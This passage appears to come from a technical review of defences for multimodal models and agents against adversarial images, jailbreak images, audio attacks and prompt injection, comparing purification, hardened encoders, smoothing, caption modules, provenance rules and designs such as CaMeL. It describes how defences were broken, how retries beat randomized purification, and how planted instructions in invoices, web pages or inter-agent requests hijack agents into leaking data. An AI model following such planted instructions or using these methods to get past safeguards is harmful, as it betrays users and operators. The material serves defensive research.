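Tests on small photographs are weak evidence of how defenses will perform on documents. Generative compression fills in missing detail, as purifiers do, and it did badly when models had to read text. A purifier that rebuilds an invoice could likewise invent a digit.

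### How DiffPure's scores fell

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 8. Lee and Kim showed that those attacks were too weak. Computing an exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues estimated it with a numerical solver. Lee and Kim imitated the purifier with fewer, larger denoising steps and computed the gradient directly through those. Under the same attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with the solver's gradient and 46.8% with Lee and Kim's.

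Other defences did worse. GDMP, a similar purifier, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%, and DISCO, one of the cleaning networks that Jia and colleagues tried on commercial models, fell from 47.2% to zero. SODEF, another defence, ended at 49.3%, below the 53.7% its classifier scored with no defence.

*ADBM* (2024) later computed the full gradient and got almost the same result for DiffPure, 45.8%. Its attack ran for 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step.

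The averaging is necessary because the purified picture depends on the random noise that the operator happens to draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) went further and gave the attacker the exact random values, and purification lost most of its robustness. Yuezhang and Wei ran the same kind of test:

| Test set and budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack, random values unknown (%) | Under attack, random values known (%) |
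|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8 | 86 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, budget 4 | 67–69 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

The 59.0% for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, is probably too high, because that attack used only a rough approximation of the purifier's gradient. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that an improved purifier by Lee and Kim scored 42.2% against an attack with a better gradient and 70.7% on clean images.

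A real service would draw new random values for every image, so an attacker couldn't know them. For a third party with one chance, the higher figures are more realistic, provided the attack is a good one. But a user attempting a jailbreak can resend the same image and get a new draw each time. If an image works on 40% of draws, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 92%.

Purification can resist attacks without restoring the original picture. Yuezhang and Wei found that purified pictures were more than three times as far from the originals as the attacked pictures had been. With its random values held fixed, the purifier shrank the differences between neighbouring pictures about fourfold, including the change made by the attacker. Purifiers that shrank these differences more were better at resisting attack.

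*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that purifiers mostly smooth an attack and rarely restore the original. This explains why some early tests were misleading. The trick Athalye and colleagues used against rounding treats the defence as if it left the input unchanged. JPEG compression nearly does, but a diffusion model visibly changes even clean pictures.

Purifiers are still hard to evaluate. *NADD* (2026) notes that rebuilding one image can take several hundred steps, and it tests adaptive attacks on only 512 images because the attacks need so much computing. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack, the standard test suite, tends to overestimate purifiers. It still uses a version of AutoAttack with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training. This is reasonable for ranking methods, but an operator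 who wants to know how often a purifier will fail should treat the scores as upper limits on its robustness.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model and leaves the image alone. The developer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(θ; *x* + δ) ]

Here *L* is the loss, now measured against the correct answer, *x* is a training image and δ is the attacker's change. The inner part finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The developer alternates between the two throughout training. If each attack takes three steps, an update needs about four forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

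Training a whole vision-language model this way takes a lot of compute, so most researchers have hardened only the vision encoder. FARE and Sim-CLIP do this for CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA and many other open models. FARE trains a copy of CLIP so that its embedding of an attacked image stays close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. Because the language model was trained on the original CLIP's embeddings, a developer can substitute the new encoder without retraining anything else. Sim-CLIP has the same aim but measures closeness differently.

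Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this convenience limits the protection, because an encoder that has to imitate CLIP can't move far from CLIP's weaknesses. They put several hardened encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and trained the rest of the model to work with each one. Their strongest white-box attack, at a budget of 8, tried to spoil the model's captions and its answers to questions about pictures:

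| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not hardened | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, hardened on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with further adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

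The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote, and it can exceed 100.

The AdvXLCLIP encoders were trained on a huge web collection of attacked images paired with text. AdvXL-G began the same way, but its developers then trained it further to classify ImageNet pictures, and it did worse than the smaller AdvXLCLIP-L. Malik and colleagues conclude that the robustness carries over because of training on images together with text. The comparison with AdvXL-G supports this, but the poor result for ViT-B/16 is weaker support because that encoder is also smaller and was trained on far less data.

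A test that needs little compute can predict which encoders will do well before anyone builds a full model around them. Malik and colleagues trained a single layer to translate each encoder's output into CLIP's, then checked how well the result classified attacked pictures. The encoders trained on web data did better in this test too.

Adversarial training failed when it started from ordinary CLIP. On clean images, the average caption score dropped from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.6% to 36.6%, and both were still zero under the strongest attack. The same training helped when it started from AdvXLCLIP-L, but only if the encoder stayed frozen. Updating the encoder as well reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

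Accuracy on clean images falls most when the task is reading. On TextVQA, which asks about words in photographs, LLaVA scored 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP. It did much better with AdvXLCLIP-L, scoring 39.0%, or 36.3% after the further training. With a larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, it reached 42.3%, so a developer who can run a bigger encoder may lose almost no accuracy.

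Running CLIP alongside a hardened encoder improves accuracy on clean images but removes most of the protection, because the attacker can target CLIP. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, LLaVA with AdvXL-G alone had a caption score of 110.4 on clean images and 75.6 under a single attack at a budget of 8. With CLIP added, it scored 125.9 on clean images and 10.9 under attack.

These are white-box results. Attack images computed on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on LLaVA with AdvXL-G, which had a caption score of 109.8 on them and 110.4 on clean images, so an outsider attacking a hidden model may be much less successful. But anyone can also download the hardened encoders and include them among the models they use to compute the attack.

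Malik and colleagues also tried jailbreak images on about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic language, and counted the replies that an automatic classifier rated toxic:

| Encoder | Budget 16 | Budget 64 | Budget 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not hardened | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with further adversarial training | 196 | 252 | 261 |

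The best model gave about a third as many toxic replies as ordinary LLaVA at a perturbation budget of 16 and about half as many at 128. The large budgets matter more here, because a user attacking the model doesn't care how the image looks. At 128, the FARE model did worse than the undefended one. Some of the remaining toxic replies may come from the prompts rather than the images. Rude language is also a poor guide to whether a model would give useful help with a crime.

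### Adding noise without rebuilding

Malik and colleagues also tested the first half of purification by itself, adding random noise to each image before giving it to ordinary LLaVA. This raised the model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the hardened models and barely changed its scores on clean images. Attacked images seem to be unstable, since noise moved their embeddings much further than those of clean images, and back towards those of the originals.

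Noise still helped against an attacker who averaged over many noisy copies, but not against a fully adaptive white-box attack, so Malik and colleagues recommend it only against attackers who don't know what the operator does to the image. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* provides the best evidence on a commercial model, though it tested only 50 images and did not adapt its attack to the noise. Noise reduced the success rate of its transfer attack on GPT-5 from 94% to 68%. A prompt warning that the image might be attacked hardly helped ordinary LLaVA.

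### A guarantee for very small changes

Randomized smoothing puts the certified radius from the VMA proof to practical use. The operator classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. With every other answer counted as the runner-up, the image formula simplifies to

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *p* is the probability of the most common answer and σ is the amount of noise. No change smaller than *R* can alter the result, even in an attack that nobody has invented yet, so better attacks can't erode the guarantee as they eroded DiffPure's scores.

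The guarantee covers only very small changes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who established the method in 2019, could guarantee correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes of up to 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, as in the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. Spread evenly over a picture 224 pixels square, a distance of 0.5 changes each value by a third of a brightness level. A common attack with a budget of 16 levels per value covers a distance of about 24, almost 50 times as far.

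Written words are further outside the guarantee than their size suggests. Turning 100 white pixels black, about enough for a short word in tiny print, moves the image a distance of 17. A useful guarantee couldn't cover such changes anyway, because a model that never responded to them couldn't read.

The method also reduces accuracy and slows classification. Cohen and colleagues' classifier got 67% of clean pictures right, compared with about 76% for an ordinary one of the same design. It is slow because the operator can only estimate *p* by sampling. With σ at 0.25, guaranteeing a distance of 0.5 with 99.9% confidence takes about 300 noisy copies even if every copy gets the same answer, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. Carlini and others later put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise, which raised the guaranteed share from 49% to 71% but made each copy slower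 to process.

Smoothing is also difficult to apply to a chatbot, which can word a correct description in thousands of ways, so no single wording would be common enough to certify. It suits questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether a platform is open.

### The multi-resolution defence and adaptive attacks

People's eyes are always moving, and most of what they see is blurred. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan modelled a defence on this and on people's apparent resistance to faint alterations. Their classifier receives several copies of an image together, each at a different resolution and with a little random noise and movement. It also combines predictions from several layers of the network, because they had noticed that when an attack changes the last layer's prediction, earlier layers often still predict the original object.

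They reported accuracy comparable to that of the best adversarial training, at a budget of 8, without training on any attacked images. Attacks on the classifier also produced changes that people could recognize as the target class, which suggested that it processed images more as people do.

Later that year, Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence with methods adapted to it and cut its accuracy from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both. The defence's randomness and its way of combining layers had hidden the gradient, much as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. Recognizable attack patterns were therefore poor evidence of robustness, though a better version of the idea might still work.

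In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences against text jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted attacks to 12 published defences, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

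An operator has to commit to a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. A test with a fixed set of old attacks reverses that order, because the defence's designer has already seen them. An adaptive test, in which the attacks are designed against the specific defence, can still miss a better attack. But a defence that has survived several independent adaptive tests deserves more trust than one with a higher score in the paper that introduced it.

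### What the methods cost and stop

The figures below come from different tasks, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Method | Lost on clean images | Extra work per image | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purification | About 9 points, CIFAR-10 | Up to several hundred denoising steps | About 46% correct (budget 8) |
| Hardened encoder with adversarial training | 5 points, questions about pictures | None for an encoder of the same size | 30% correct, up from 0% (budget 8) |
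| Random noise | Very little | Almost none | Fails if fully adapted |
| Randomized smoothing | About 9 points, ImageNet | Hundreds to 100,000 passes | 49% guaranteed, for tiny changes only |

A hardened encoder looks like the best choice for a general assistant. Most of the extra work happens during training, and it reduces misperception, the harm most specific to images. A defence that only stops harmful output, such as the text-trained one that Rando and colleagues tested on images, can't correct a wrong description. But the hardened LLaVA still lost about 40% of its correct answers under attack, and nobody knows how well the method would work on a much larger model. An early-fusion model like Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder to replace, so its developer would have to harden the whole network.

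None of these methods is meant to stop written instructions. They may even make such attacks more effective, because an encoder that reads well under difficult conditions will also read the attacker's message well.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have said publicly that they purify images or use adversarially trained encoders in their main assistants. If they do either, the protection is far from complete, since Jia and colleagues' altered photographs still fooled the August 2026 models more than half the time. In the browser tests in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with 100 images. Its success rates in the main tests were 64–93%, so the 100 images may have been unusually effective.

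## Replacing the image or recording with text from a separate module

An operator can have a separate module, usually a smaller model, convert the image or recording into text and pass only that text to the capable model. The capable model then receives no pixels or sound samples, whereas purified images and hardened encoders still give it continuous inputs.

The text can be a free-form caption of a picture, the words on a page copied out by text recognition, or a speech recognizer's transcript of a recording. A module can also fill in a form whose fields allow only certain answers. Computer screens don't need a perception model, because operating systems and browsers already supply a structured list of the buttons, menus and text on the screen. This list, called the accessibility tree, exists for blind people's screen readers.

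### How much gets through

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so a 50-token caption carries at most about 780:

| What the capable model receives | Length | Most it can carry (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Image, 224 pixels square | 150,528 numbers | 1.2 million |
| Accessibility tree of a complex screen | 10,000 tokens | 156,000 |
| Long caption | 561 tokens | 8,800 |
| Short caption | 50 tokens | 780 |
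| Transcript of 3 seconds of speech | about 10 tokens | 156 |
| Yes-or-no answer | one choice | 1 |

The long caption's length is the average that Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *CapProbe*. The accessibility tree is much less of a bottleneck than a caption. Its 10,000 tokens may be a low estimate, since *EntWorld* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports trees of tens of thousands of tokens. A vocabulary as large as Gemma 4's would raise all the text totals by about 15%.

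The capable model never receives the pixels, so a pattern tuned to its weights can't affect it. The attacker has to make the module write something harmful, which then acts on the capable model as an ordinary text attack. For jailbreaks, accepting images therefore adds almost no risk, because the user could have typed the same words.

A third party may still gain a lot, because 780 bits is enough to encode a sentence. An instruction to forward a message to a particular address takes about 20 tokens, and a false report that a platform is open takes about five. Even a single bit can do harm if it encodes the wrong answer to an important question. NVIDIA describes prompts written inside images as a common tactic against older systems that used text recognition to convert images to text. An accurate module helps such an attacker because it copies the instruction correctly.

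### Restoring the language model's refusals

The main evidence for this design is about jailbreaks. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave five open vision-language models harmful typed questions, each with a harmless picture that the question didn't depend on. Most of the models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture, while all five did so nearly 100% of the time without it.

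Their method, ECSO, tries to recover those refusals in four steps:

1. The model answers the question with the image, as usual.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption of the image with the question in mind.
4. The model answers again from the caption alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

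They tested LLaVA-1.5 on generated pictures with a harmful phrase written underneath. ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from about 49% to 86%. (The paper gives the starting figure as 32.1%, but the eight categories in its table average 48.8%, which also fits the 37.6-point improvement in its abstract.)

The added instruction probably accounts for some of the gain, since typed versions of the same questions got harmless answers 82% of the time, less often than ECSO did. Removing the image also helps. When Gou and colleagues left it in beside the caption in the last step, harmless answers to the harmful typed questions fell from 91.8% to 85.6%, and the drop was larger when the harmful content was in the picture.

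In ECSO, however, the same model sees the image, judges the answer and writes the caption, so an attacker with the model's weights could try to compute an image that corrupts every step. The tests included no computed images. ECSO also starts only after the model has noticed a harmful answer, so it doesn't help when the model misreads a photograph.

ECSO barely changed the models' scores on ordinary questions, but it almost never used a caption on them, because the models wrongly flagged at most 4.6% of their ordinary answers. The scores are therefore little evidence that models answer about as well from captions as from images. Replacing images with captions may also improve safety less in recent commercial models, on which professional red teamers did about as well with text as with images.

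### Attacking the captioning model

An attacker who knows which module an operator uses can design an image to fool it. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested this on agents that used a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. The attacker could alter one picture, such as the photograph of a product they were selling, and could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels. The picture took up less than 5% of the page. In each of 200 tasks, the attacker had a specific goal, such as making the agent add the product to the user's cart or report the wrong colour.

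The agents ran on GPT-4o, and some also received captions of the pictures on the page:

| Attack | Captions with the attacker's message (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered picture, captions from an open model | 92 | 31 |
| Altered picture, captions from GPT-4o | 38 | 19 |
| Altered picture, no captions | – | 10 |
| Text added to the page | – | 40 |

The open captioning model tripled the success rate of altered pictures because the attacker could compute gradients through it. To attack GPT-4o's image perception directly, the researchers had to use transfer attacks computed on four versions of CLIP. With the captioning model in place, a seller who could alter only a picture did nearly as well as one who could write to the agent.

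These agents also received a screenshot, so GPT-4o had some chance to notice that a caption didn't match the picture, which an agent given only captions could not do. The attack's success also depends on how readily the capable model follows instructions. The same attack succeeded 67% of the time on the older GPT-4V.

Prompting GPT-4o to trust the picture over the text and to ignore hostile instructions had no effect, and paraphrasing the captions lowered the attack's success rate only to 27.5%. A consistency check, in which GPT-4o captioned every picture separately and overwrote any caption that disagreed, cut the success rate to nearly zero. But 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures, so the check needs many extra calls. An attacker could also target GPT-4o's own captions, which Wu and colleagues estimate could succeed up to 38% of the time.

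An operator can keep the module's weights secret, but this probably helps less than it did in 2024. The transfer attack by Jia and colleagues made recent commercial models misdescribe pictures more than half the time, and those models would make the same mistakes if used as captioners. Adding a hardened encoder is more promising, and a small module takes less compute to harden than the capable model. If the module only has to choose between fixed answers, the operator can also use randomized smoothing.

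### Attacking the speech recognizer

Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech needed a separate computation for each recording. Later attacks on Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recognizer, reuse one short sound across recordings. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Vyas Raina and colleagues found a 0.64-second sound that, played before someone speaks, made Whisper transcribe nothing in more than 97% of recordings. A follow-up, *Controlling Whisper*, made the recognizer translate speech when it was set to transcribe.

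An attacker can prepare such a sound without knowing what anyone will say. Unlike Carlini and Wagner, the attacker can't choose the words of the transcript, but an empty transcript could be enough to get abusive speech past a filter that checks only text. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) extends the approach to models that process audio directly. Speakers can also use these methods to alter their own speech and protect it from commercial recognizers, as in *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025).

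### Screens as text

The accessibility tree avoids the weakness of captioning models, because software produces it and altered pixels can't change it. But a web page's author writes much of the tree's content, including labels that sighted users never see. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) planted instructions in a calendar site. The instructions hijacked an agent in 9 of 104 attempts when it received only the tree and in 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot, a difference well within chance.

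Early agents worked better from text than from screenshots. On *OSWorld* (2024), a set of 369 computer tasks, GPT-4 models completed about 12% of tasks when given the accessibility tree and 5% when given screenshots. *EntWorld* also found that the tree beat screenshots overall, and that agents did best with both. But the tree has gaps. Older business software often labels its controls incompletely, and *A11y-Compressor* (2026) notes that a plain version of the tree doesn't show which dialog box is active, so an agent may try to click something behind it.

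The best recent models seem to need the tree much less. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, tested 2,910 short tasks on web pages, such as filtering a table or moving a slider:

| Model | Tree and screenshot (% success) | Screenshot only (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 63.3 |
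| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 48.9 |

An agent with the tree could also select a button by its number, whereas an agent with only a screenshot had to give the exact position to click. Some of the gap may come from inaccurate clicks. Because every agent received a screenshot, the results can't show how much a model would lose if it had only text. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) raises the concern that benchmarks may ask agents to use elements with better labels than the rest of the screen. If they do, they overstate the tree's usefulness.

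The larger drawback of a text-only agent may be that it can't use some software at all. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on desktop computers, phones and websites, and gave them only screenshots because accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of the tasks, while people completed 77.3%. On Linux, the three leading models did better than people.

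### What captions lose

A caption's author has to guess what someone will want to know. In an example from *RAVEN* (2026), a caption describes chicken thighs as "meat in a refrigerator", so a later search for chicken thighs fails. In *Read Before You Use* (2026), captions of a whiteboard omitted that someone had crossed off some of the dates. Of 245 cases that originally held enough information to answer a question, only 61–67% still did after captions replaced the images.

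In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models describe 657 pictures, then gave only the descriptions to a text model that answered about 50 multiple-choice questions on each picture. GPT-5 got about 98% right when it could see the pictures, and the text model got about 90% right using GPT-5's captions. The drop was 5 points for product pages, 7 for documents and 14 for scenes a robot might face. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the drop on the robot scenes was 29 points.

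Very short captions did much worse. Captions from the leading commercial models that averaged 21 words scored about 54%, even with partial credit when the text model declined to answer. Lengthening captions to 317 words raised scores by about 34 points on average, and lengthening them further to 471 words added less than half a point. A 50-token caption is therefore probably too short for general use, but a 317-word caption can carry about eight times as many bits.

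Huang and colleagues used more detailed questions, about 74 per picture. Claude Opus 4.8's captions, which averaged 349 tokens, were enough to answer 54.4% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's longer captions were enough for 68.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to write questions. Most of the failures were omissions. When the text model classified a question as answerable, it was right about 93% of the time, so a capable model can often detect when a caption lacks the necessary information. It could then send the module a follow-up question, though every free-text reply gives an attacker another opportunity.

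Replacing an image with a caption can even improve accuracy on problems that need reasoning. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 44.0% of physics problems from the diagrams, 55.9% from its own captions and 62.1% from human-written captions. The captions also covered the physical principles involved, so writing them may have been a useful first step in reasoning. With their own captions, four open models either gained less than one percentage point or lost up to three.

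A module can also let a strong text-only model answer questions about images. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called RAPID. Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone averaged 42.0% on seven tests of mathematics, science and logic, and 53.2% when it passed text to Qwen3-8B, a better reasoner. The gain depended partly on training the module for this job, since a pipeline with ECSO's captions averaged 44.9%. RAPID's module also passes on a tentative solution, which the text model can't check against the picture.

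A caption sometimes helps by leaving out details in the image. *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026) describes a system that estimates flood damage partly from aerial photographs. When captions replaced the photographs, GPT-5-mini's average error on damage severity fell from 14.5 to 11.5 percentage points, apparently because the photographs were taken after the water had receded, but its estimates of how far the flood had spread got worse.

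### Transcripts and direct listening

Transcription loses little when only the words matter. *AzeroS* (2026) compares models from the Qwen2.5 family on VoiceBench, a test of spoken requests. A model given the requests as typed text scored 77.5, a pipeline that transcribed the speech first scored 76.1, and the AzeroS model, which takes audio directly, scored 72.9. Direct models did better on AIR-Bench, a test where emotion and speaking style matter.

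Findings about noisy recordings conflict. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that pipelines handled background noise better. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the opposite. Its direct model scored 0.058 higher on average in noise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.112 higher in the heaviest noise. That study tested only one direct model, so the right choice may depend on the model and the language.

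The two designs also make different mistakes. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the recognizer sometimes got a key word wrong and led the language model to misinterpret the request, while the direct model often recovered the meaning. But the direct model turned "rap" into "rock" in a request it otherwise interpreted correctly.

Pipelines can be much slower. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported that the model replied to speech in 0.32 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for an older pipeline built on GPT-4. The older pipeline also had a slower language model and a separate stage to read the reply aloud, so transcription caused only part of the delay.

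A module can pass on some of the speaker's tone without passing on the sound. If it labels each request with one of eight tones, such as calm, angry or distressed, the label adds only 3 bits to the transcript.

### An invoice from a stranger

Suppose a company's assistant can read email and make payments, and a stranger sends the company a photograph of an invoice for €480. The stranger may have altered the pixels, printed an instruction to the assistant in small type, or asked for too much money.

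If the assistant views the photograph directly, it is open to all three attacks, but it also has the most evidence to work with. It might notice that the logo looks wrong, or that someone has written over a digit by hand.

When the module writes a free-form caption, an alteration tuned to the assistant's weights has no effect. An alteration tuned to the module could still make it write the attacker's message. A stranger who prints the instruction doesn't need an alteration, because a good module transcribes all the text, including small print. The caption may also omit the overwritten digit, and the assistant can't check the image for it.

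With fixed fields, the module can output only a supplier (one of 200 known names or "unknown"), an amount up to €9,999.99 and a due date within the next year. Ordinary software rejects anything else. The fields carry about 7.7, 19.9 and 8.5 bits, or 36 in total, and no combination of their values forms an instruction.

The stranger can still make the module read €480 as €4,800, which is a valid amount. To catch this, the company has to compare the invoice with its original order or have a person approve the payment. The form also excludes things honest suppliers write, such as offers of a discount for early payment.

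A 100-character notes field would have room for the discount, but at about 660 bits it would also easily fit the instruction that the form was meant to keep out. A box marked "contains other information", which sends the invoice to a person, would add only one bit.

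## Limiting who may send images and what they can influence

An operator can let the capable model see every picture in full but restrict where pictures come from or what the assistant may do after seeing one. These restrictions limit how many people can try to fool the model and how much they gain if they succeed, but they don't make it harder to fool.

### Rules about where images come from

The simplest rule is to accept images only from the user. This stops a third party who plants a picture on a web page or in an email, while people can still photograph their boilers and blind users can still point a camera at a letter. It has no effect on jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker. An assistant under this rule can't look at product photographs while shopping, open a scanned attachment on its own or operate a computer from screenshots. Users also pass on other people's pictures, so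 a stranger's invoice can still reach the assistant and appear to have the user's approval.

A stricter rule accepts images only from a particular device, such as a hospital scanner or a camera on a production line. An attacker can't submit an altered file and has to put something in front of the lens instead. Faint alterations may not survive being printed and rephotographed, but writing on a sign will still be legible. The rule suits single-purpose machines, but it would prevent nearly everything people do with images in a general assistant, since they couldn't upload screenshots or saved pictures.

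Verifying where an image came from is more flexible. A camera can sign each photograph with a secret key, and changing even one pixel slightly afterwards makes the check fail. This catches an attacker who alters a genuine photograph, but not one who photographs a false notice. Resizing or cropping also breaks the signature. The editing software can add its own, but then the operator has to trust that software too. Old photographs and screenshots generally have no signature, so requiring one would exclude most of what people send. An insurer could instead accept every picture but pay claims automatically only when the photographs are signed.

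*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule in Google Chrome's agent that keeps the model from receiving embedded frames from sites unrelated to the user's task. This should remove many advertisements with little downside, but a malicious product photograph on the shop's own page would still reach the model.

Refusing images in the most dangerous subject areas, such as making pathogens or explosives, would force users who attempt jailbreaks back to text, so it helps only as much as images give them an advantage over text. The service must also recognize the subject, which it may not be able to do from the text alone. FigStep's typed messages looked harmless because the forbidden request was in the image. The restriction would also affect legitimate users, such as a microbiologist with a photograph of a culture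 plate or a chemistry student with a diagram of a molecule.

A service can also limit repeated uploads of nearly identical images. This obstructs attackers who estimate gradients by sending queries, and it reduces retries against a randomized defence. If an image gets past purification 40% of the time, cutting five attempts to two lowers the attacker's chance of success from 92% to 64%. But a transfer attack may need only one upload, and an attacker can open several accounts. The limit would also inconvenience someone retaking a blurred photograph and disable an agent that operates a computer, because its successive screenshots are often almost the same.

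### Rules about what happens afterwards

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the assumption that attackers will go on fooling language models. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to build an agent that follows the rule, at least in part:

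| Pattern | How the agent works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Very little through outside data |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | Gives each document to a separate model, which returns a short, restricted answer | Get their own document misjudged |
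| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted material | Corrupt what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | Writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Corrupt the values the program handles |
| Context minimization | Deletes the user's prompt before writing the reply | Use any other material the agent still reads |

The patterns reduce usefulness more in some jobs than in others. An email assistant told to send today's schedule to the boss loses almost nothing by planning first, because nothing in the calendar should change who receives the message. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer change its query after seeing the first results. A fixed plan can also be less safe than it appears. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent permitted only to find and move files could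 still move sensitive ones to a public drive.

Map-reduce works well for a folder of scans. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accountant. A separate model looks at each scan and answers only yes or no. An attacker who controls one scan can use a written instruction or altered pixels to get that scan wrongly included or left out, but can't affect the others.

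Many systems ask the user to approve consequential actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones, and that even a careful user can miss information hidden in an email as non-printing characters. Reviewing a message is also harder by voice than on a screen. Approval probably works best when requests are rare and contain the fact that needs checking. A user who remembers an invoice for €480 may notice a request to pay €4,800, but a request to "continue" gives them little to check.

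### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM pattern with a program that keeps track of data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the total of today's invoice to their accountant:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the total, send it to the accountant.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the invoice, it calls a second model, which reads the document but has no tools.
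3. The interpreter stores the total without showing it to the planning model. It also attaches a record, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as having two parts: where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's policies. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

If the invoice contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, it may fool the reading model, but the program has no step that sends the list. The attacker can still make the reading model return the wrong total.

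*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that delegate work to each other. Injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it.

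Despite the 0.2% result, such a group may still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows its design. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked the agents to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent never acted on the instruction, but the program it had written pasted the summary into a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A caption of a hostile image could pass between agents in the same way. Sending untrusted values through a separate channel reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, but the agents completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

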